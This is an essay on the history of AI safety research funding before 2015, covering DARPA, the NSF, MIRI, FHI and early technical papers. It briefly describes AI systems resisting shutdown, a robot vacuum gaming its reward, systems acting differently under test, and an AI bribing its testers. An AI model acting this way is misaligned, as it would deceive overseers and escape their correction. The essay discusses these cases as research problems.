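The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors and unusual cases in data that lead a system to misclassify things. Other groups covered systems that people cannot monitor, badly specified requirements, agents that do harm while they explore, and deliberate attacks. The smallest of the eight groups, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh called "undesirable behavior", contained proofs about agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They put another central topic of the narrow field, AI systems whose goals do not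 match human preferences, in a larger group on lack of control. The most common method was to develop an algorithm and test it. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation, but did not claim that existential risk is unimportant.

The review shows convincingly that most peer-reviewed safety research is not about existential risk. It is weaker evidence about the share of all safety research, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded most papers that had not passed peer review, as well as online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the narrow field's discussion takes place. They acknowledged both limits. The word "robust" also brings in a lot of research that many people would call good machine learning. For example, a classifier that copes with mislabelled photographs is more accurate, but whether it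 is also safer depends on its use.

The review provides even less evidence about the period before 2015. Its chart of publications by year begins in 2015, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh observed growth from 2016 onwards. One of their 11 starting papers, on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, dates from 2000, so some relevant work existed. But although the field was broad in 2023, it may have been narrow or nearly empty ten years earlier.

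### Which count fits the question

A good argument for the broad sense is that the usefulness of research for safety depends on its content. A method for monitoring an autonomous aircraft is equally useful whether or not its inventor worries about human extinction. On this view, AI safety was already an established part of engineering with hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, and the newcomers of 2015 renamed it.

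People who use the narrow sense reply that the older work starts from a specification. An engineer can prove that a train controller never opens two conflicting routes because somebody has written down which routes conflict. Nobody knew how to write down what goals a machine more capable than its makers should have, or how to keep it correctable if those goals were wrong, and more funding for work on train controllers would not have answered either question.

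Some projects are hard to place on either side. Tucker (2014) reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* that the Office of Naval Research would pay five universities $7.5 million over five years to study moral reasoning in robots. That is $1.5 million a year, almost as much as MIRI and FHI spent together. According to Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, the project aimed to identify what makes up human moral competence and to build robots that "can reason and act ethically". Giving machines human values is a central topic of the narrow field, but this project was about robots working alongside people, and Farquhar did not count it.

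He counted a project at Duke University on building ethics into AI and another at Carnegie Mellon on verifying AI-based machinery because the Future of Life Institute funded them. His figures exclude similar research funded by the Navy or the NSF. Some of the growth he recorded after 2015 may therefore be existing kinds of research under a new label. Relabeling cannot explain most of the growth, since technical work at universities accounts for only $1.22 million of the $6.56 million in 2016.

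The narrow count is the right one for testing whether AI safety was undone science. The definition concerns research that some group identified as missing, and the people who complained before 2015 wanted work on machines that could outthink humans, not on better train controllers. By that standard the research was very scarce. Even with the whole Navy project added, Farquhar's total is only $3.25 million, or about 1.8% of the NSF division's budget. MIRI and FHI were doing some of the research, but incomplete or ignored research also counts as undone.

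The broad count still matters for the later conditions because it shows that federal agencies were willing to fund safety research. An explanation that blames the agencies therefore has to account for why they funded one kind and not the other. The count also shows that trained people and some relevant methods already existed.

### Why absence is hard to prove

Someone who wants firmer proof than one man's estimate could search grant records for AI safety projects before 2015, but finding none would not prove much.

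One reason is that the vocabulary has changed. Norbert Wiener's 1960 paper has "automation" in its title, and MIRI's founders spoke of "Friendly" AI. Terms that Juric and colleagues searched for, such as "reward hacking" (when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend) and "interruptibility" (whether people can safely stop a system), became common only around 2016. Researchers who studied the same problems in 2005 would have used other terms, so a search for the modern ones would miss their grants. Searching for older words such as "safety" and "control" returns thousands of projects on factories and aircraft, which somebody would have to read.

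Some research never had a grant, because professors can work on a question in time their university already pays for. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, co-wrote a 2013 article on safety engineering for artificial general intelligence, which Juric and colleagues cite as a survey of the field. Farquhar's figures have no entry for Louisville. A few such cases would add more to the number of papers than to total funding, but they show that even the narrow field was slightly larger than two organisations.

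Public records omit an unknown amount of research, including classified military projects and unpublished work inside companies. The National Security Agency took part in the federal work on high-confidence software and helped run its conferences, but NITRD notes that the agency does not report its spending, so the $208.4 million excludes it. There is no sign that any of this unreported work dealt with the loss of control over very capable AI before 2015, but public records cannot rule it out.

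The most serious gap in the evidence about undone science is the lack of a public record of rejected proposals. The NSF publishes the grants it makes but keeps the proposals it rejects confidential. In 2014 its computing directorate funded 1,682 of the 7,436 proposals it received, or 23%, and outsiders cannot read the more than 5,700 others. If twenty of those had been for research on how to control a superintelligent machine, the public grants database would look the same as if nobody had applied. Evidence that people wanted to do the research has to come from what they published and said at the time.

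## Who had asked for the research, and whether it could have been done

Before 2000, hardly anyone outside the scientific elite asked for research on controlling very capable AI. Critics of computing in that period wanted restraint instead. MIRI and FHI later wanted the research, and part of it was feasible by then. Two university computer scientists had already published a worked example in 1994, partly funded by the US government.

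### Warnings and requests

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a paper for a government defence committee. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the only practical use of such missiles was to "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that his refusal was a formality, since the researcher could get the paper elsewhere.

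In the letter, Wiener refused to share his work but did not mention money. He came closer to refusing military money in January 1947, when he cancelled a talk at a symposium on fast calculating machines. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he cancelled because the military was paying for the event.

In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener described the fast computer as an ideal "central nervous system" for machines that sense and act by themselves. In his 1960 article on automation, he warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. This is the central worry of AI safety in the narrow sense, but Wiener did not call for a research programme on it. He did complain about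 how science was organised, because he wanted scientists to be independent, whatever they chose to study. In a lecture reported in Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he objected that wartime urgency had pulled young scientists into large projects before they could work freely on their own.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, among computer scientists worried about nuclear war. In 1983 DARPA announced a five-year, $600 million plan to develop computing, including AI, for military use. Three CPSR members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, wrote a reply, which the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted from a professional journal.

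Ornstein, Smith and Suchman attacked the plan's promise that computers could make reliable decisions in unpredictable battles. American missile-warning systems regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise had set off one and a flock of geese another, and an operator had caused a third by mounting a training tape on the wrong drive. Each time, people with common sense had been able to step in. The three doubted that anyone could program common sense, because nobody can list in advance what everyday knowledge a situation will require.

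They did not ask for research to make military AI safer. They thought that reliable decisions might be impossible in such circumstances, for computers or people, and called the search for a technological solution "futile". Asking for safety research would have weakened their own argument. The campaigners against chlorine later faced the same problem.

CPSR came closer to asking for different research around 1990, when its executive director, Gary Chapman, started the 21st Century Project with $100,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that he wanted to direct technology policy "toward peaceful, productive, and environmentally sound goals". This was a demand about priorities, but it was very general and did not mention the control of advanced AI.

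MIRI and FHI were the first organisations that clearly wanted the research itself, and they did as much of it as their small budgets allowed. MIRI sought money mainly from private donors. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, argued in *Superintelligence* that more talented people should work on how to control a superintelligent system.

Bill Hibbard made the most explicit request for public money. He worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had published on superintelligent machines since 2001. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) listed who was paying for research on how to avoid harm from AI. The US Army Research Office and other military bodies funded work on the ethics of military robots. He named MIRI, which relied mostly on charity, as the most important source of funding for work on the general problem. Other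 people worked on it during time they were paid to spend on something else. Hibbard wrote that "my research is supported by my pension" and called public funding "the obvious next step".

The pension shows that Hibbard worked without a grant, but not that a funder had turned him down, because he does not mention applying for one. Even the first version of his book dates from 2014, so his call for public money came at the very end of the period, if not after it.

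Nobody outside the universities is known to have asked for AI safety research in the narrow sense before 2000, when MIRI began. The 2010 definition of undone science therefore does not cover the earlier decades, however little research was done then.

### Were the askers a counterpublic?

A counterpublic is an organised group that disputes the official view of the public good, so Wiener, as one man, was not a counterpublic. Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations, but otherwise he too was an individual advocating for a cause.

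CPSR best fits the description of a counterpublic. At its peak in 1988 and 1989 it had 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters, and it openly disputed the Pentagon's account of what would make the country secure. Its stance hurt the group and some of its members. Finn and DuPont report that a major conference refused it a booth, and that some members lost opportunities because the military paid for so much computer science. But CPSR did not ask for the research, which leaves MIRI and FHI.

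There is a good case for counting MIRI and FHI as a counterpublic. Both were tiny, and MIRI had no university behind it. They also directly challenged the elite view held by most experts, because they thought that the whole field was heading towards a possible disaster and that the public would suffer for it. When Open Philanthropy began looking into the subject, it tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. It concluded that the risks had received limited attention from them before the open letter of January 2015. Hess allows a counterpublic to include scientists, and his definition does not require its members to be poor or powerless. The members of CPSR were mostly professionals with secure jobs.

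The case against calling AI safety research undone science starts with its donors, who included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. FHI was also part of one of the world's most prestigious universities. Frickel and colleagues traced undone science to privileged people's control of research agendas. If wealthy people are asking for the research and can fund some of it themselves, the theory seems to blame the wrong people.

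In AI safety, a few highly educated people spoke on behalf of all humanity, including people not yet born, though nobody had asked them to. No harmed community spoke for itself, as the people affected did in Norco, Louisiana, and in the case of the drug DES. Norco residents sampled the air outside their own homes, and the daughters of women who had taken DES had the cancers themselves.

The experts were also less united than the case for a counterpublic suggests. Hibbard describes a panel convened in 2009 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they recommended more research on minimising unexpected outcomes. Part of the profession's elite was asking for something close to AI safety research in the broad sense while doubting the reasons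 for the narrow kind.

The objection about donors is weaker than it looks, because rich people who cannot persuade a profession are still on the losing side of the argument. By 2014, rich supporters were funding less than $2 million of work a year, and Frickel and colleagues themselves say that elites disagree with one another.

The lack of a harmed community matters more, but it follows from the kind of danger, because a catastrophe that has not happened yet has no victims who could organise. The definition requires a social movement or civil society organisation, and MIRI meets this requirement as an independent non-profit. If the definition required victims, it would exclude every attempt to prevent a new kind of disaster. FHI is a more doubtful case because it was a university institute. On balance, the condition holds from 2000 onwards, though this rests on one small organisation. AI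 safety lacks the injustice that makes cases like Norco so persuasive.

### Who would have benefited

If very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, almost everyone would benefit from research that prevented it. The definition requires only a potential benefit, so this condition seems easy to meet.

Hibbard nevertheless provides a reason for doubt. He considered the political risks of AI greater than the technical ones, and showed how little a design would need to change for its benefits to become narrow. Suppose that an AI system chooses between outcomes by adding up how much each person values them. It can give everyone equal weight, or it can weight people by how many shares they own in the company that built it:

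| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Outcome B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The system picks B with equal weights and A with the other weights, although A is worth nothing to two of the three people. Hibbard's fair version also gives extra weight to gains by the least satisfied, which would favour B further. The system could be equally reliable and obedient in both cases, so research on making AI do what it is told could help whoever gives the orders, but would help everyone else only if the orders are good.

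The condition is still met, because preventing a machine from escaping all human control would help nearly everyone. But how widely people would benefit depends on political arrangements that technical research cannot provide.

### The case that nobody could have done it

In 2000, a sceptical funder could reasonably have told anyone who asked for this research that there was nothing to study. Programs of the time could play chess or read handwriting, but none could pursue a goal in the everyday world, notice that it was being tested, or persuade its operator not to switch it off. A safety researcher would have had to guess how a future machine would be built and then how it might fail.

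The guesses could easily have been wrong in a way that made the results useless. Hibbard, who wanted the research, explained why. Engineers made the self-driving cars of 2014 safe largely by hand, deciding what objects a car should recognise and how it should respond, for instance by waiting for a cyclist coming up on the right. They could do this because the car's model of the world was simpler than their own. A much more capable system would learn its own model, which might be too complicated for any person to understand, and its designers could no longer write such rules into it. Safety methods developed on simple, hand-built programs would then fail on the more capable systems that needed them.

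Hibbard's proposal for testing AI has the same problem. In his design, one AI system learns a model of the real world, including its people. The AI under test then acts inside that simulated world. Human testers watch a recording only after the simulation ends, so that the AI cannot offer them a bribe during the test. He wrote the scheme out in equations, but nobody could have built it, because no existing system could learn such a model.

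On this view, AI safety research before 2015 was undoable science, like testing every chlorinated chemical in the Great Lakes. A funder who waited was sensible, because the same money would buy far more research once there were capable systems to experiment on.

The objection is a good one, but it implies that researchers who tried would have made no progress, and at least two pairs of them made some.

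### A program that would not delete your files

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), subtitled "a call to arms", took up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked how a program could avoid doing harm while carrying out an order. In one of their examples, a software agent told to get disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

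Their agent was a planner. Such a program has a list of facts about the world and a list of possible actions with their effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Weld and Etzioni added a type of rule called "dont-disturb". For a condition C, such as "this file is either backed up on tape or still on the disk", the rule is:

- if C is true of a file in the starting state W₀, it must also be true of that file in every later state W₁, W₂, ..., Wₙ.

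The agent must not make anything worse, but it does not have to repair violations it found when it started. This rule takes priority over direct orders.

Suppose that the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex to free some space. It compares the effect of this action with the rule and works out that deletion would break the rule if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four options:

1. Disavow the effect, if it was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex still exists.
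2. Confront it. Some actions have a harmful effect only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that these do not arise. This fails too, because deletion removes the file whatever the conditions.
3. Evade it, by making the exception in the rule apply. The planner can copy paper.tex to tape first.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

The agent therefore either backs up the file before deleting it or leaves it alone. If it can't find a safe way to free the space, it should disobey the order.

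Checking an action is quick, taking time proportional to the number of its effects multiplied by the length of the rule. The search can still become much longer, or never end, because the planner has to look for safe plans that may be hard to find.

A second, weaker type of rule, "restore", makes the agent clean up after itself. For example, if it decompresses old mail files to search them, it should compress them again. Orders take priority over this rule, since most people would rather have the job done with a little mess than not done at all.

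Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that their agent had to know everything relevant about the starting state, that nobody else could change anything while it worked, and that every action had to have a predictable result. They thought the most important open problem was relaxing these assumptions. They were also unsure whether such rules were the right way to represent harm. A rule about files protects only files, so somebody still has to think of everything worth protecting.

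The University of Washington's Royalty Research Fund, the Office of Naval Research (two grants) and the NSF (three grants) funded the work, according to a note on the paper's first page. Twenty years before Elon Musk's donation, then, public agencies, one of them military, helped pay for research on how to stop an autonomous agent from doing harm. This counts against any claim that these agencies would not fund research on the subject, but it does not show that they chose it. The note gives only grant numbers, and Weld and Etzioni may have won the money for general work on planning and spent some of it on this paper.

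Pynadath and Tambe (2001) gave at least one direct answer to the call to arms seven years later, when they presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* at a workshop on software agents in Seattle.

### Working out what somebody wants

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a program points for particular results, and the program learns to collect as many points as it can. Ng and Russell's algorithms instead start with the observed behavior of someone who already acts well and estimate the reward function that person is following.

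This matters for safety because reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Berkeley paper co-written by Russell, repeats an example from the 2010 edition of his textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each piece of dirt it picks up does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again. A program that learned what its owner wanted by watching them would not depend on anyone writing the reward correctly.

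If a person's behaviour is the best possible, the action they take in every situation must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. Each comparison gives an inequality, and any reward function that satisfies all the inequalities could explain the behaviour.

Usually far too many reward functions fit a person's behaviour. If a commuter chooses the left road every morning, and L and R are the rewards for the left and right roads, an observer learns only that L ≥ R. The commuter may like the left road much more (L = 100, R = 0), slightly more (L = 1, R = 0.99), or no more than the right (L = R = 0). A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that fit, and then had to add a way of choosing among them. They gave three algorithms, two for when the observer knows what the person would do in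 every situation and one for when the observer has only examples.

Russell had posed the problem in 1998. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, his motives included understanding animals and people, whose rewards nobody can see directly, and teaching machines by demonstration. Weld and Etzioni said they worried that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. Neither paper was written to prevent a catastrophe, so by purpose neither belongs to AI safety in the narrow sense, but both show what somebody with that purpose could have done at the time.

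Ng and Russell's 2000 paper also bears on the claim that early results would not transfer. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng developed the idea in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off different aims. The 2016 Berkeley paper called the approach "certainly relevant" to giving AI the right goals, but argued that the person and the robot should cooperate instead of the robot only watching the person. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) still cites the 2000 paper, and Parr (2024) presented it to students at Brown University in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*.

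The problem and the mathematical way of stating it have lasted. One of the main methods for training today's chatbots is related, because it fits a reward function to people's choices between answers. Weld and Etzioni's technique transferred less well because it checks actions against a readable list of facts, which a neural network doesn't have.

Two successes are a small, biased sample. People remember these papers because later researchers found them useful, while early work that led nowhere is hard to find. The two papers show that useful research could be done before 2015, but they cannot show how much of a larger early programme would have succeeded.

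### What could have started in 2000

The undoable objection is right about some subjects and wrong about others. Sorting present topics by what researchers need in order to study them gives roughly this:

| Topic | Workable in 2000? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding harmful side effects | Yes | Weld and Etzioni had a method for planners in 1994. |
| Learning goals from human behaviour | Yes | Ng and Russell had algorithms for it. |
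| Faulty reward functions | Yes | A simulated vacuum cleaner is enough to study them. |
| Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves | Yes | They need logic and proof-checking software, which existed. |
| Legal liability for autonomous systems | Yes | Lawyers do not need a working system. |
| Keeping a system correctable | Partly | Theorists could analyse it, but no program was able to resist correction in earnest. |
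| Whether a system behaves differently when tested | Partly | Researchers could describe the problem, but no program could recognise a test. |
| What happens inside large neural networks | No | There were only small ones. |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | No | No program reasoned at length in ordinary language. |
| Whether safety training carries over to new situations | No | There were no general-purpose models to train. |

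"Yes" means that a competent researcher could have made progress, not that they could have solved the problem for today's systems. The last three topics account for a good deal of current research, and no change in funding could have started them in 2000. So DARPA, the NSF and companies can be blamed at most for neglecting the topics above those three. Most of these were cheap to study because they needed only salaries and ordinary computers. Weld and Etzioni did their work with a handful of grants.

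Correctability is the hardest to classify. A theorist in 2000 could have shown with pencil and paper that a machine built only to maximise a fixed reward will usually have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it gets no more reward afterwards, and could have looked for designs without that flaw. But a design that worked on paper might have depended on a clearly written goal that its makers could inspect and change, and large neural networks do not have one.

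## How DARPA, the NSF and companies chose what to fund

DARPA, the NSF and companies chose AI research in different ways, and a proposal on the long-term safety of AI would have met a different difficulty at each. Suppose two researchers wanted $200,000 a year for the pencil-and-paper project that a theorist could have begun in 2000, on how to design a program that never has a reason to avoid being switched off. That is about the size of an average NSF computing grant in 2014. No such proposal from before 2015 is publicly known, so one can only estimate its chances from how these funders treated other work.

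### ARPA's early grants

In the 1960s ARPA mostly chose people and let them choose the questions. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office from 1962 to 1964, believed that one should "Fund people, not projects!" Koch and Peterson (2024) quote him in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers. Money reached a laboratory roughly as follows:

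1. ARPA's director gave the head of the computing office a budget and largely left him alone.
2. The office head picked a university group that he thought excellent, without asking outside reviewers.
3. The group received a large grant, often for several years, and decided for itself what to work on.
4. The leading researchers met ARPA's staff and helped them plan the next year or two of projects.

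In 1963 MIT received $2.2 million for Project MAC, whose main purpose was to let many people use one computer at the same time. About a third of the project's annual budget went to AI, with "few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon became the other favoured universities. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher who benefited from the system, later called it "very political" and said that students of a few of the field's founders were "in".

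If Marvin Minsky at MIT or John McCarthy at Stanford had cared about the off-switch problem, either could have put a student on it without asking anyone. Two unknown theorists would have had much less chance of getting funded. Robert Taylor, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1966, could not remember funding an individual's work. ARPA wanted teams that aimed at very large advances, and Taylor assumed that individuals could find money elsewhere. The National Research Council adds that each head of the office could choose his successor, which kept the same vision of computing in place for years.

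### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans objected to the military's influence over university science. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Pentagon from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. He said the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today, officials replied that the figure was their total for relatively basic research, much of which bore on current or potential military needs.

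The strict wording lasted only a year. The next authorisation act required only "potential" relevance and let the Secretary of Defense decide what qualified, as Physics Today reported in 1971. But the National Research Council thinks that the amendment, and the mood behind it, had a much longer effect, shifting government research towards shorter-term work. The Pentagon passed several basic computing programmes to the NSF. Around this time, ARPA's computing office also gave AI its own budget line, so the office's director had to justify AI separately to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress.

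It is less clear how much this changed things for the favoured laboratories. The National Research Council describes researchers who felt constrained by demands for interim reports and tangible results, although their funding hardly fell. Koch and Peterson argue that DARPA went on protecting the leading groups into the 1980s. For researchers with friends at the agency, showing military relevance was partly a formality. Feigenbaum recalled that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about military needs, and that they explained the military value of their work so poorly that DARPA's staff wrote the explanations instead. Stanford's own copies of the proposals did not contain these explanations.

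George Heilmeier, who came from industry and directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, took relevance more seriously. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for Britain's research council, and an American panel had raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money out of robotics and towards research with a defined mission. Robert Kahn, who became head of the computing office in 1979, recalled that his main instruction was to make AI "produce something that would be useful".

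The off-switch project could have passed a test of military relevance, since generals presumably want to be able to stop their own weapons. But the 1969 wording would have required the researchers to name a specific military function that depended on the answer, and in 1970 no weapon was capable enough to resist its operator. The later wording would have been easy to satisfy if someone at DARPA had wanted the project enough to write the paragraph justifying it.

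### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, the military plan that CPSR attacked. The National Research Council puts the commitment at $1 billion over ten years, which is more than CPSR's figure. DARPA now started by picking the machines it wanted, including an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. It then worked out which abilities these would need, such as vision and speech recognition, and paid contractors to develop them. About 60% of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software or AI were established defence companies.

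The programme helped more than double federal spending on AI in four years:

| Federal spending on AI ($ million) | 1984 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research, DARPA | 21.6 | 36 |
| Basic research, rest of the Pentagon | 10.5 | 15 |
| Basic research, civilian agencies | 12 | 35 |
| Applied research, DARPA | 56 | 151 |
| Applied research, rest of the Pentagon | 0.5 | 27 |
| Applied research, civilian agencies | 5 | 10 |
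| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

Between 1984 and 1988, applied research rose from 58% to 69% of the total. Basic research's share fell, but its funding nearly doubled, and more than half of that increase came from civilian agencies. Researchers with theoretical questions about AI therefore had more federal money to apply for, but a smaller share of it was at the Pentagon. The National Research Council warns that the line between basic and applied research in these budgets was somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

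Researchers had to persuade programme managers who could not always judge the work. Koch and Peterson cite a DARPA-commissioned history that describes managers of this period as lacking the technical knowledge to assess what they were paying for. The researchers kept a "code of silence" and did not embarrass one another at review meetings. The managers watched the audience instead, and took nervousness or a wandering talk as a sign of trouble.

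Strategic Computing would probably have paid for a reliable stop button on the Army's vehicle, but probably not for a general theory of machines that accept being stopped, because none of the three applications needed one. The vehicle had no goals beyond following a road, and engineers could stop it by cutting the power.

### Scored competitions

The next change came from speech recognition, on which DARPA had spent about $3 million a year from 1971. The aim was to recognise 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. At the end, one Carnegie Mellon system came close to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, and the researchers and DARPA's managers argued about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA cancelled the planned second phase.

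In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to avoid such arguments. It became known as benchmarking, and Koch and Peterson describe how it worked:

1. DARPA chose a task, such as turning recorded speech into text.
2. It held back a set of recordings that no team had heard.
3. Each team's program transcribed them, and its score was the share of words it got right.
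4. The team with the best score won the grant, and all the teams had to share their methods.

The score was crude, because a program lost no more points for dropping "not" from an order than for dropping "the". But researchers could use it to settle disputes that years of discussion had not. In the first competition, in 1987, a statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a program based on hand-written rules. In 1988, with five more teams taking part, the statistical model won easily.

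This result is a good argument for benchmarks, which help outsiders as long as their ideas raise the score. An unfashionable idea beat the establishment's favourite because the judges looked only at the score. Peer reviewers, or a programme manager who listened to leading linguists, might well have turned it down.

Competitions spread from speech to language and computer vision, and companies began to sponsor them. Koch and Peterson report that a record score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as the main thing a paper needed to appear at a leading machine learning conference. Papers had once included learning curves, which show how a program's accuracy grows with the number of examples it learns from. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these curves, so researchers got less credit for methods that learned from fewer examples. The National Research Council had already noted in 1999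 that yearly tests spread the best speech techniques quickly but may have reduced the range of approaches that researchers tried.

The change was gradual, so how odd our imaginary proposal looked would have depended on its date. In the 1990s and 2000s, theorists still did well by proving how much data or computing time a learning method needs. A mathematical paper about off switches would have looked less odd in 2005 than in 2015, when most of the field was trying to set performance records on large datasets.

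A competition on the off-switch problem would have needed a way to score entries. Researchers could have built a simulated world in which an operator sometimes reaches for an off switch, and counted how often each program stopped the operator from using it. But in 2005 no program would have interfered unless its makers had designed it to, so every ordinary entry would have scored 100% and the contest could not have distinguished between them. Some other safety problems were easy to score. For Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting agent, for instance, researchers could have counted the irreplaceable files it destroyed.

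Benchmarks can measure qualities other than accuracy. Koch and Peterson mention safety as a value that a field can measure and try to increase. But DARPA decided what to measure, and it chose tasks with military and commercial uses.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The best evidence on more recent choices comes from the Department of Defense's published calls for research proposals. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and kept the department's 9,292. After dropping non-PDF files, they had 7,187 documents, dated from late 2007 to late 2023.

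The researchers used software to search the documents, find calls that recur from year to year, and group passages by topic. They then read a few of the documents closely, including three long-running series of calls for basic research and some of DARPA's calls on battlefield AI. They present the result as indicative, not as a statistical survey.

Their main finding is that even calls for basic research steer applicants towards military uses. A 2024 call for university fellowships invites "blue sky" research and quotes the Pentagon's definition of basic research, which excludes specific applications, but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". Applicants therefore have good reason to describe their questions in the Pentagon's terms, and perhaps to start thinking about them that way.

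Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument in funding calls, which they name "one small problem". The funder praises a technique, admits that it fails under realistic conditions, and treats that failure as a reason to fund work on fixing it. For example, a 2011 call on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, criticized existing models for describing "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people.

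Researchers also influenced the agency. New techniques appeared in the calls soon after they became prominent among academics. In one social science call from 2013, successive revisions changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time. Researchers also made their case to the agency directly. In a 1994 report for ARPA, AAAI, the main American society for AI, presented research areas where advances "could enable intelligent systems to meet national needs".

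The off-switch project could have fitted this pattern if its researchers had presented loss of control as the small problem holding back autonomous weapons. But they would then have been promising to make such weapons usable, and a finding that no safe design existed would have been awkward for everyone. It would also have helped if the subject had been fashionable at universities, but it was not fashionable there before 2015.

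In 2017 and 2018, some funding calls described deep learning as having "crippling fragility", and several prohibited applicants from using it. Managers could therefore refuse a popular method because they did not trust it. By about 2020, funders were treating the same kinds of fault as research problems to solve.

The study has limits as evidence about AI safety. A call shows only what an agency hoped to buy. About half of the period studied falls after 2015, and Widder and colleagues did not search for calls about safety, so the study does not show how many there were. They are also open critics of military funding, and one of them, Suchman, had co-written CPSR's reply to Strategic Computing some forty years earlier.

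### The NSF's programmes and reviewers

A researcher with an idea first has to find an NSF programme to send it to. The division that handles most AI research listed Robust Intelligence as one of its three areas in its July 2007 call for proposals, *Information and Intelligent Systems* (2007). The 2008 call, *Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS)*, made the three areas the division's core programmes and invited small, medium and large projects in each.

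According to the NSF, Robust Intelligence took over five older fields: AI and cognitive systems, computational neuroscience, computer vision, human language, and robotics. The name was mostly a label for where to send work on AI, so a proposal did not have to be about robustness in any strict sense.

In a 2015 letter to researchers, the NSF said that robust systems should keep working when sensor readings or a user's commands are incomplete, wrong or manipulated by an adversary, and when the system "learns, adapts, self-modifies ...". It invited proposals on systems that monitor, assess and repair themselves, so that they "behave as intended". Self-modifying programs were one of MIRI's main subjects, so by 2015 part of the narrow field would have found a suitable funding programme. However, the letter comes from the very end of the period and does not show that the NSF wanted such work in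 2005.

Military funders used the word "robustness" in a way that had less to do with safety. In a 2014 call, AFOSR, the Air Force's office for basic research, defined it as the ability to achieve high performance under difficult conditions. A machine with the wrong goal could be very robust by that definition and also very dangerous, because it would keep pursuing that goal through broken sensors, bad weather and enemy interference. The off-switch researchers wanted almost the opposite, a machine that a person can easily interrupt. In an ordinary performance test, an operator's attempt to turn the machine off would count as another disturbance for it to overcome.

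The early history of computing suggests what happens to a subject without its own funding programme. The NSF began with divisions for physics, chemistry and biology but none for computing, so computer science relied for years on another field's budget, even though the young subject had support from industry and the military. By 1955 the NSF's mathematicians were making a few grants for computer science theory, including recursion theory, the branch of logic that deals with what can be computed at all. The National Research Council says these projects received less than 10% of the mathematics budget. The NSF opened its first computing office, a small one, in 1962 and a larger one in 1967, which spent nearly 90% of its money that year on computing services for universities.

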